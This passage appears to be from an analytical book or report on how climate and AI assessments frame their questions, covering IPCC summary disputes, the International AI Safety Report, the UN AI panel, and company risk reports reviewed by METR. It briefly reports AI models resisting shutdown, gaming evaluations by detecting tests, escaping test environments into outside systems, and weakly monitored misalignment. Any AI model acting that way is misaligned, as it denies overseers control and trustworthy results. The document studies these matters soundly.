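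The governments did not change the evidence. Some of the deleted charts remained in the longer Technical Summary, which the scientists control, and the blog Stochastic Trend (2014) reprinted them. But far more people read the 33-page summary, and they were now less likely to see where emissions were growing.

Some critics concluded that scientists should be better insulated from governments. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), in *Political implications of data presentation*, disagree, although they helped write the panel's report. They think line-by-line approval gives governments a stake in the summary, making it harder for them to ignore later. National Geographic (2014) reports that they want scientists and policymakers to talk more and start earlier.

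Earlier talks would bring the panel closer to Millstone's order, because governments would settle the categories before they saw the charts. They might not have helped much here, since each country already knew its own emissions and could work out which grouping would embarrass it. Because they had to reach consensus, the governments might have agreed on no grouping. An easier reform would be to change what the panel does when governments disagree. In 2014 it deleted the references and attached the objections to its minutes, but it could have kept the charts and printed the objections underneath.

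### Why the pathways relied on carbon removal

Design shaped another of the 2014 findings without any government deleting text. To show how the world could keep warming below 2°C, the panel relied on integrated assessment models, which are computer models that link the economy, energy use, land and the climate. Research teams used them to produce hundreds of pathways, each a possible course of emissions up to 2100. In *Betting on Negative Emissions* (2014), Sabine Fuss and colleagues counted 116 pathways in the group most likely to stay below 2°C. In 101 of them, the world takes more carbon dioxide out of the air than it emits in the second half of the century. The pathways mostly did this with bioenergy and carbon capture, which uses power stations, hardly any of which existed then, to burn plants that have absorbed carbon dioxide and store the gas underground.

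The models' purpose explains much of this. Most of them calculate the cheapest way to reach a target by 2100, and they discount future costs. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of emissions costs 50 dollars today and removing one in fifty years will cost 300. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the later removal counts as 26 dollars, so the cheapest pathway relies on removal later. At 2% it counts as 111 dollars, so the cheapest pathway cuts emissions now. Johannes Emmerling and colleagues tested this with a real model in 2019. When they lowered the rate from 5% to 2%, the world temporarily exceeded its carbon budget by 16% instead of 46%, and the pathway included about 300 billion tonnes less removal later.

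The carbon budget alone did not require so much removal. The panel estimated in 2014 that the world could emit about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2011 and still have a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C. Emissions were close to 40 billion tonnes a year. If they had fallen in a straight line to zero over fifty years, the total would have been about 1,000 billion tonnes (half of 40 × 50). That would have been extremely difficult, and most modellers assumed that demand for energy would keep growing and that governments would not manage so steep a cut. They may well have been right, but these were assumptions about society, and a reader of the pathways could easily mistake the large removals that resulted for a fact about the climate.

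The panel did examine scenarios without carbon capture. Its 2014 summary reported that ruling out the technology raised the cost of meeting the strictest target by a median of 138%. That median came from only four model runs, because many models could not reach the target without carbon capture. The figure therefore understated the difficulty of meeting the target in the models. It also gave planners no information about lowering energy demand, an option few teams had explored in depth.

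After the Paris agreement of 2015, governments asked the panel for a report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. The report, published in 2018, illustrated the choice with four pathways, which used bioenergy with carbon capture to remove 0, 151, 414 and 1,191 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100. The pathway with none depended on work by Arnulf Grubler and colleagues, who had modelled a world that uses much less energy for the same comforts, although it still needed forests to absorb some carbon. All four pathways had the same target, so the range came from assumptions about how people would live and what they would build. Okruhlik's point about rival theories applies here too, because the panel could compare only pathways that somebody had already modelled.

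### Scientists as mapmakers

Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist at the Potsdam institute, co-chaired the group that wrote the 2014 report. Two months after the session in Berlin, Edenhofer, Kowarsch and Flachsland (2014) gave a talk on how scientists can be relevant to policy without prescribing it. *Cartography of policy paths* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) developed the answer as a mapmaker metaphor, which Grunwald borrowed for the German parliament's office. In this metaphor, scientists map several routes and the consequences of each, and politicians navigate.

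Like Habermas, Edenhofer and Kowarsch reject the decisionist model and follow Dewey in treating aims as open to revision once people know what reaching them involves. In their bioenergy example, a government wants to stay below 2°C, learns that the cheapest route would use vast areas of farmland for energy crops, and then reconsiders the route or even the target. Pete Smith and colleagues estimated in 2016 that bioenergy on the scale typical of the 2°C pathways would need 380 to 700 million hectares, one to two times the area of India. In Edenhofer and Kowarsch's view, mapmakers should show such side effects next to the costs, and work them out with several disciplines and the people affected.

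Carbon removal fits this model well in one respect, since the maps showed that the cheapest routes relied on a technology nobody had built on that scale, and critics could object. But Edenhofer and Kowarsch say more about how to present the routes than about how to make sure that the important ones are on the map. Freeman's remark applies to them too. A map is useful because it omits things, so somebody has to choose what to omit, and here the omissions largely resulted from using models that calculate least-cost routes. Edenhofer's institute runs one of these models, so it makes sense to ask people who don't build them which routes are missing.

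The panel has moved in that direction. Its 2022 report on limiting climate change included separate illustrative pathways based on low energy demand, renewable energy and heavy use of carbon removal. Even so, the share of pathways that use an option is not the probability that it will be needed. In the panel's 2014 report, 101 of 116 pathways relied on net carbon removal, but that 87% reflects which pathways research teams chose to run and submit. Ten more teams working on energy demand would have changed the figure without any change in the climate.

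The dispute over income groups is harder to fit to the mapmaker model, in which scientists draw the map and politicians choose the route, because in Berlin the politicians could also delete parts of the map. Edenhofer complained afterwards that the authors' attempt to be explicit about assumptions had come "under attack". He and Kowarsch warn that assessments sometimes win wide acceptance by leaving out controversial matters that readers need. Drawing more maps, with emissions grouped by region, by income and by past responsibility, might have reassured some delegations that the authors favoured no side, but it would also have given the others more to delete.

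## What two international AI reports were set up to find

Two groups of scientists now review the evidence on AI for the world's governments, and both promise, like the climate panel, to inform policy without prescribing it. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and its second edition appeared in February 2026. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Both groups deal mainly with general-purpose AI, but they worked within different limits, so comparing them helps show how much those limits matter.

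### Thirteen risks, then eight

Both editions of the Safety Report sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three kinds. These are the sections under each kind:

| Kind of risk | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
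| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

Bengio and colleagues restricted the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. In a footnote, they list bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the issues that only the 2025 edition addressed.

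The 2025 edition covers ways AI might harm people such as a job applicant rejected by biased software, an illustrator whose pictures a company used without permission, or residents of a town that shares its water with a data centre. The 2026 edition is mostly about criminals, weapons, systems that fail or escape control, and people who lose their jobs or rely too much on machines. Malicious use fills four of 13 sections in 2025 and four of eight in 2026, so it looks like a larger part of the problem, but only because the team dropped other topics. A reader who missed the footnote might think researchers had solved the problem of bias.

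The definition of emerging risks doesn't settle which topics belong in the report. The 2026 edition kept labour markets, although software well short of the frontier can replace workers. It dropped the sections on the environment and market concentration, although training the largest models takes the most electricity and only a few companies can afford to build models at the frontier. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists "concentration of power" among the edition's subjects, but no section has that title.

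In another foreword, Bengio gives two reasons for the change. Uncertainty about emerging risks is high, which makes careful analysis especially valuable there, and a narrower report complements other efforts, including the UN panel. Putting the most work into what governments understand least is sensible, but a review can also be useful where evidence is plentiful, because governments could act on it sooner.

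The division of labour with the UN has worked less well so far. The Safety Report's planning phase ended in July 2025, a month before the UN created its panel. The panel's July 2026 report covers bias, privacy and the environment, but more briefly than a full chapter would. Copyright gets almost no coverage in either report, since the panel mentions it only in passing.

Bengio writes that the team narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation" but doesn't name the people it consulted. Two advisers, Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, assisted him during planning. Nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations sat on an Expert Advisory Panel, which gave "technical feedback only" on the content. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded, provided the secretariat. The writing team had full discretion over the text, and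 Bengio had final responsibility.

Governments commissioned the series, but under the formal rules the scientists decided this edition's scope. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute commented on a draft. Comments at that stage can lead to corrections, but rarely to a new chapter.

The team included people who disagree with each other. Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who took opposite sides in the dispute over evidence-based AI policy, were both in the writing group. So was Sayash Kapoor, a sceptic about estimates of extinction risk, whose co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. Such disagreement makes it harder for a weak claim, for example about biological weapons, to get into the report. It helps less with topics the plan excluded, because nobody is drafting text about them.

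### How military AI dropped out of the UN panel's mandate

Diplomats, not scientists, set the limits of the UN panel. In September 2024 governments adopted the UN's *Global Digital Compact*, an agreement on digital cooperation in which they promised to create the panel. A draft circulated by the UN that June had a sentence describing the governments' commitments, with no exception for armed forces. The next draft added "in the non-military domain" to the end of that sentence, and the phrase stayed in the final agreement.

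The exception did not immediately carry over to the panel. In February 2025 the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) proposed a broad mandate that included early warnings about new AI technologies and mentioned no military limit. ICC (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce, reproduced the numbered paragraphs of the first full draft with its comments. Those paragraphs contain no such limit either, and would have let a committee of 20 experts "define research areas" for the panel.

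The phrase then returned and became more restrictive. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, issued on 4 June 2025, "non-military" only described the Compact. In the third, issued on 24 June, the negotiators wrote that the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. The fourth, from 17 July, limited "the activities of the Panel" to the non-military domain.

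Together, the changes replaced a phrase about an earlier agreement, which left the panel free to study what it liked, with a limit on its activities. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) nevertheless described the June wording as a clarification. None of these drafts identifies the governments that wanted the limit.

The UN General Assembly adopted the final text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel's task is to synthesise existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. It must publish one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs "as it deems necessary".

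The words deleted during the negotiations had less effect than the prohibition that was added. The first full draft called for the panel to identify "model biases", and the Chamber of Commerce asked what that meant. The resolution omits the phrase, but the panel could still write about biased AI because "risks and impacts" was broad enough to include it. The prohibition kept the panel from covering autonomous weapons in the same way.

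*Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by Global Partners Digital, a group that campaigns for human rights online, had warned while the limit was still weak that many AI systems have both civilian and military uses, and that leaving these out could hide effects on human rights. For example, software that tracks faces in a crowd works in much the same way for an army and for the police.

The panel interpreted the limit broadly. In a section on the scope of its mandate, it explains that it doesn't discuss military applications, lethal autonomous weapons, or the military side of chemical and biological misuse. It does cover such misuse by people who don't act for a state, and lists it among the questions on which the evidence is insufficient. A government that wants to know whether AI-assisted biological weapons are more likely to come from lone attackers or from other governments will therefore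 find only the lone attackers covered, although there is no biological reason to separate the two.

The panel might have argued for a narrower reading, because the limit appears in the resolution's preamble and not among its numbered decisions. But the General Assembly may decide in 2027 whether the panel continues, so the panel's members have little reason to make that argument.

The Safety Report has no section on military uses either, although no resolution prevented one. It does report that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations, whereas the UN panel's summary attributes such attacks to "criminals and bad actors". The difference may come from the UN's mandate or from an editor's choice of words.

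### Forty members from 2,600 applicants

The negotiators also changed how the UN would choose the members. *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, describes a May 2025 plan for a 20-person appointment committee, half nominated by member states and half appointed by the Secretary-General. A revision three weeks later dropped the committee. According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the Secretary-General would instead issue an open call and recommend a closed list of 40. Global Partners Digital complained that this gave states too much control over the choice.

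Other changes strengthened the rules. The early June draft only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but drafts from late June onward required it. The resolution also bars UN employees from membership and allows at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The criteria were expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and balance between regions, between women and men, and between developing and developed countries. These criteria are reasonable, but thousands of different panels could have met them. The FAQ doesn't name the people who chose the members, and the abandoned committee would have made the selection easier to examine.

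The General Assembly voted on 12 February 2026 to appoint all 40 people on the list. The United States had asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), also reports an objection that the panel overreached the UN's mandate. The dispute seems to have been more about whether the UN should have such a panel than about the people on the list.

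The objection matters because American companies hold much of the unpublished information that a panel on AI would need. The Safety Report has a similar gap. Bengio and colleagues list China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated its advisers.

The UN's rule on nationality gives the countries that build the most AI a small share of the seats. According to the panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters and China has 15%. Each country has two members, or 5% of the panel. The rule suits a body that has to speak to every government, and it probably affected what the panel noticed.

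The bibliography shows the members' influence more directly. The panel estimates that over 1,000 languages have the social and digital foundations for AI to include them but remain unserved, a figure from a paper that Anna Korhonen, the Finnish member, co-wrote. Its explanation of why AI produces fluent text more easily than true text comes from an article that Bernhard Schölkopf, a German member, co-wrote.

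That does not make either finding suspect, because the UN chose these people for their research. But a different 40 from the same 2,600 would have brought other papers, and, as with the surgeons and their operation, nobody can say which panel would have been right about what matters most.

### What the panel reported

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and finished its preliminary report in about three months. It held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. United Nations (2026), a press release, announced the report on 1 July, a few days before governments discussed it in Geneva. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

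The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) defines "balanced" as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This is close to what impartiality means here, and it doesn't require equal space for good and bad news. The definition covers how the panel reads evidence, but not how it chooses subjects. The panel acknowledges that it considered only "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, and deciding what is pressing requires a judgement about what people should care about.

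Because the resolution asked about opportunities, the panel examined evidence that a report on risks could pass over. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease. It saved thousands from blindness, but it worked with an existing care network that could treat the people it identified. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but worse on a later test. Students with a tutoring system that gave hints did 127% better during practice and had a smaller loss on the later test. The practice scores alone would lead a reader to recommend both tools, though the later test might not support either.

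The panel also covered people who hardly appear in the Safety Report's table of contents. For speakers of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, translation software has turned smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides". In 11 countries of the global South, an estimated 1.2 million children have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. Systems already in use cause these harms, and a study of risks from the most advanced AI could miss the mistranslations even if it were carried out perfectly.

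The panel found mixed evidence on AI's economic effects. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The members take this as a sign that the same technology has different results under different institutions. They also warn that most economic studies cover rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so the panel's evidence was narrower than its wide geographical mandate.

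### Whether the members are independent

The UN's main assurance is that members serve in a personal capacity and have to disclose their interests. The resolution requires the UN to make voluntary donations public, but not to publish these disclosures. The report lists each member's country but not their employer, and some members come from the private sector. Readers have to look elsewhere to find out whether an AI company's employee helped write the pages on AI companies.

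Governments can also influence the panel by nominating candidates, commenting on its work up to twice a year and deciding on its future. The panel has said it "stands ready to take on new tasks" that member states set, an offer the resolution did not require. Its donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

The panel has safeguards that address much of this concern. Each member has formally promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The UN does not review or approve the findings, and governments can't edit the text line by line, as they do with the climate panel's summary. Staff from a UN university helped with the drafting but answer to the panel on content.

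The report also contains findings unwelcome to companies and governments. The panel wrote that assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It also cited a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable ratings to countries with tighter control of the media.

That is better evidence against direct interference than against caution. The panel describes an AI imitation of a head of state's voice that told people not to vote, but doesn't name the country. It names Romania, whose constitutional court annulled a presidential election, only in a footnote. Diplomatic habits like these make a sentence harder to check, even if they don't make it false. Publishing the members' employers and declared interests would take very little work and would do more to address doubts about the panel's independence than another promise of it.

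### Where description becomes advice

Both groups say they don't prescribe policy. In the UN report, however, the members write that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and that regulators must shift attention from the content people see to the systems that select and spread it. They describe "a balanced approach to AI governance" as combining binding laws with voluntary measures. Here "balanced" refers to a mix of policies, no longer to an unbiased reading of data, and a government can want only binding laws, or none, without misreading any data.

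The panel's view of the UN raises the same difficulty. Its members start from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum on risks of this scale, and later call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for a continuing dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists. The United States disputes the UN's role, and no experiment could settle the disagreement. Because the panel assumed the premise from the start, its suggestion of a UN platform is little evidence that the premise is true.

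A defender can answer that these sentences are implicitly conditional, which is a good answer for the goals but not for the means. If a government wants to protect children from chatbots that encourage suicide, as nearly every government does, then evidence about how companies respond to legal incentives is relevant. The panel also did not invent goals such as human rights and sustainable development, which the General Assembly had already adopted. The German parliament's office defends its own judgements in much the same way. But governments that agree on protecting children still disagree about whether to ban a product, make its maker pay for harm or educate parents. The panel could have written "if governments want X, the evidence suggests Y" and kept all its useful content.

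The Safety Report contains fewer sentences of this kind. Its choice of subjects can still influence policy. The chapter on risk management has sections on company practices, technical safeguards, openly available models and making society more resilient, but none on slowing or stopping the development of AI. Bengio and colleagues do not recommend against stopping it, but a minister who uses the chapter as a list of options may never consider doing so.

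### What both reports found

If two reports with different designs reach the same finding, the finding probably doesn't depend on either design. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached it separately. If a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a careful review reaches the right conclusion about it 80% of the time, one supporting review raises the claim's probability to 80%. A second supporting review raises it to 94% if done separately, leaves it at 80% if copied from the first, and raises it to about 86% if there is an even chance that it was copied.

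The Safety Report and the UN report are only partly independent. Besides Bengio, at least two people worked on both. Schölkopf and the Brazilian computer scientist Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to the Safety Report and are members of the UN panel. The panel repeatedly cites the 2026 Safety Report, including for its remark about developer goodwill. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments in almost the same terms as Bengio and colleagues, so that idea gains little support from appearing twice.

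The finding that AI systems have become harder to test has better support. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The UN panel agrees, and cites experiments on whether models know they are being tested, which other researchers can repeat. It adds that models score almost perfectly on more and more standard tests, so those scores no longer show which of two very capable models is better. These findings don't depend on whether a report covers opportunities as well as risks, or on how many countries are represented.

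Both reports also conclude that AI already helps attackers break into computer systems. The Safety Report relied on security analyses by AI companies, among other sources. By July the UN panel could add newer evidence from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after it began using advanced models to find them. The different mandates do affect the emphasis, since the UN panel gives as much attention to defenders who use AI as to attackers. But a government could rely on either report for the finding that AI has become good at finding weaknesses in software.

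Both reports also find that AI has spread unevenly. Bengio and colleagues estimate that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The UN panel connects this gap with missing infrastructure, since a quarter of the world's people are still offline.

The Safety Report dropped the environment as a subject, so the UN panel's findings on it are more usefully compared with GAO's. The UN panel found no standard way to measure and report AI's use of resources over its whole life cycle. GAO, with a different team and different questions, had already found a similar gap in companies' reporting. The lack of data is therefore a firmer finding than any published estimate of AI's total resource use.

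Both groups also warn that people may lose control of highly autonomous AI. Their agreement is least independent on this finding, because Bengio helped to lead both efforts and has spent recent years warning about that danger. The UN panel's consensus adds some support, since 40 people could have objected, although some may have deferred to a famous colleague. The evidence itself is better support, such as the laboratory cases that the panel cites, in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Readers can examine those cases without relying on either group's judgement.

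Agreement between the reports also can't correct for limits they share. Neither has a section on military AI, and both concentrate on general-purpose models. The UN panel warns that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking countries, and the Safety Report draws on much of the same research. If AI behaves differently in a war or in a village clinic, both reports could miss it.

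## Who sets the questions in AI safety tests and company risk reports

The Safety Report and the UN panel could review only tests that somebody had already run. AI companies run many of the most informative tests, on models outsiders cannot use yet, and publish some of the results in risk reports. These reports go through the same steps as a technology assessment, but the company studies its own product: it picks the topic, writes the scope, does the research and accepts the result.

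### Which dangers get on the list

A company begins by choosing its threat models, which describe who or what could cause a harm and by what steps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has three. In the first, the company's own models pursue aims that nobody gave them while doing sensitive work. In the second, AI takes over so much of AI research that progress moves faster than the safeguards. In the third, somebody uses a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

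*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that none of the three main verdicts in Anthropic's report is about hacking. Yet the company had held back its Mythos models from general release between February and June 2026 until it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks, and it covers hacking in other documents.

The section on the first threat model rests on eight claims, and the seventh is that "threat modeling is sufficient". So Anthropic also judges whether its own list of ways things could go wrong is long enough. The section ends with several pages of checks, including a review by Claude, the family of models under assessment. Claude may well spot errors in the argument, but its approval is weak evidence when the assessment is about whether Claude can be trusted.

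OpenAI has changed the list of dangers it tracks. The first version of its framework, from 2023, tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a second list of subjects for research. It removed persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with it through its rules for users and by investigating misuse.

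In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI described the update as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". A risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, and it must meet all five criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Each criterion is reasonable alone, but together they exclude a lot. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that talked a few dozen users into harming themselves would fall far short of that. A model that slightly influenced millions of voters would probably fail the measurability test, and perhaps the novelty test too, because propaganda is not new.

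Requiring that a danger be measurable also tends to reinforce itself, because a company has little reason to develop a test for a danger it doesn't track. OpenAI's research list partly offsets this. Some critics objected to the removal of persuasion, while others welcomed the clearer categories (Fortune, 2025).

### Lists that governments write

Three months later, in July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, written by independent experts, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Signatories with the most capable models must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation covers the use of persuasion or deception against large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI signed, so it has to assess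 persuasion for European regulators even though its own framework had just dropped it.

The code's list of risks also reflects choices. The first draft, from November 2024, named large-scale discrimination and automated AI research too, but the final list of four risks includes neither. Signatories must look for further risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over how they treat these. The fixed list means that signatories must assess the risk of manipulation, but they set their own levels of acceptable risk and justify them to the Commission's AI Office.

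When the British government launched its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it promised to examine all the risks, from bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The minister responsible, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work wouldn't change. That may be true of the work already under way, but a new project on biased recruitment software would fall outside the institute's new focus.

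The same institute provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, whose next edition had no section on bias. No published evidence shows that one decision led to the other, and Bengio gave different reasons.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the American government asked the standards agency NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use to decide what to check. A company could follow a guide revised this way in full without ever checking whether its software treats women worse than men.

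The plan also told the government's AI testing centre to examine Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's views. When the centre tested DeepSeek's models that September, it found that they repeated misleading Chinese official narratives about four times as often as American models did. The finding is useful, and there's no reason to think the count was wrong. But the centre tested only for Chinese narratives, so the results couldn't show whether any model repeats misleading claims that suit the US government.

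### The level that triggers action

Once a danger is on the list, the company decides how capable a model must be before the company has to act. A threshold that is too low holds back harmless models, and one that is too high allows the release of dangerous ones, so the choice involves inductive risk. Companies promise to set the threshold in advance.

AI companies have found it hard to keep defining warning signs in advance. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company's policy no longer contained everything it had promised. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy, and that the current one did state which capabilities would require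 the fourth level. The current policy did not include the detailed "warning sign evaluations" Anthropic had originally promised, which are tests that would show a model was getting close to those capabilities. Without them, the company decides whether a result is a warning after seeing it.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy again. The August 2026 report lists thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, both changed since the previous risk report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the policy ultimately depends on trust because the company can change it at any time.

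A threshold can also be too vague for anyone to tell when a model has crossed it. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had expert teams use the model on biological problems for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, almost 80% more than the 8.4 days for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, which suggested that the danger had grown. But no team's plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which suggested that the danger was still small. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold for biology. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what number would have changed it.

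### From tests to a verdict

Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic's researchers found small details of a test can change its results, including whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended and even the order of the options. They also warned against single-message tests, because people usually get harmful information out of a model step by step. If a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of messages, the chance of at least one harmful answer over five messages is nearly 10% (1 − 0.98⁵), even if the user doesn't get any better at asking. Two companies may therefore report 2% and 10% for equally risky models because one tested single messages and the other tested five-message conversations.

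AI companies can also drop testing requirements or pause tests. OpenAI's 2025 framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models trained further for a particular purpose. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, criticised this as a quiet reduction in its commitments, though he was glad to see the framework updated. Anthropic paused many of its tests with internet access after Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports four such cases. The pause was prudent, but the four cases are also a good reason to learn what models do online, and tests without internet access can't show that.

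The company then judges the results and decides how much to publish. Outside reviewers usually join at this stage, when most of the choices have been made.

### What METR was shown

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, reviewed several of Anthropic's reports in 2026 and had different access each time. In March, METR reviewed a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, saw passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR found that another report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR then published an updated review next to the original, because it expected Anthropic to change the public report.

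The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covers the misalignment section of the August report. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight". They had only the company's internal version of the report, so they could read Anthropic's account of its evidence but could not check the evidence itself. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and its comments led to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions.

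Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models low as of July 2026, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause it. The company's safeguards and training were much smaller reasons. But they called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

One of their doubts was about how well Anthropic monitors its models. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a factual question, and better records of what the monitors caught and missed could settle it. Withholding the examples also gave readers of the public report a more favorable picture than readers of the internal one, though neither report contained a false sentence.

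Their more basic doubt was about the design, as they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. The trial with 300 patients, which would probably miss a rare harm, has the same weakness. Suppose a reader is 80% sure beforehand that the risk is low, and the company's methods produce the verdict "low" 95% of the time when that is true. If the methods also produce that verdict 70% of the time when the risk is high, it raises the reader's confidence only to about 84%. If they produce it just 10% of the time when the risk is high, the reader's confidence rises to about 97%. More results from the same methods would hardly help.

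How long the verdict holds depends on why the risk is low. Good training may keep the risk low in the next model too, but if the risk is low because the models can't yet do much damage, the next model could change the verdict. Anthropic and its reviewers therefore agreed that the risk was low but disagreed about how long it would stay low. Since the reviewers had only one section to examine, nothing prompted them to ask whether hacking deserved a section too.

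In November METR published a review of the section on automated research, this time with far better access. The work took about 11 weeks and included internal data and interviews with employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It also found that the public report understated how much the company's progress was speeding up. Outsiders can criticise an assessment's design from the text alone, but they could hardly have found that understatement without the company's data.

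METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. A few days later Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz objected, although METR's figure was for a somewhat newer model. Suppose a company has promised to act when AI doubles the speed of its research, and its best estimate is 1.9 but 3 is possible. If it has to act only when a doubling is more likely than not, it can carry on. If it has to act unless it can rule out a doubling, it must act. The same estimate leads to different decisions, so a threshold is incomplete unless the company also says who has to prove that it has or hasn't been crossed.

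### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons for wanting to do much of this themselves, since they know their models best and METR's most important finding in November depended on data that only Anthropic had. These are reasons to let them propose threat models and tests. They are weaker reasons to let them decide which harms matter, because an engineer who understands a model thoroughly may know little about the teenagers or clerks who will use it.

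AI companies also need some secrecy. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that some of its safety information could help malicious people and that some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. The company redacted much of METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster and so make the risks worse.

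That is a serious reason to hide the causes of the speed-up, and also a convenient one for a company with competitors. It doesn't justify hiding the questions, because a developer can usually publish its threat models, thresholds and test conditions without helping anyone build a stronger model, though the details of a test on biological weapons may have to stay secret. Anthropic does publish most of this, so outsiders can criticise it.

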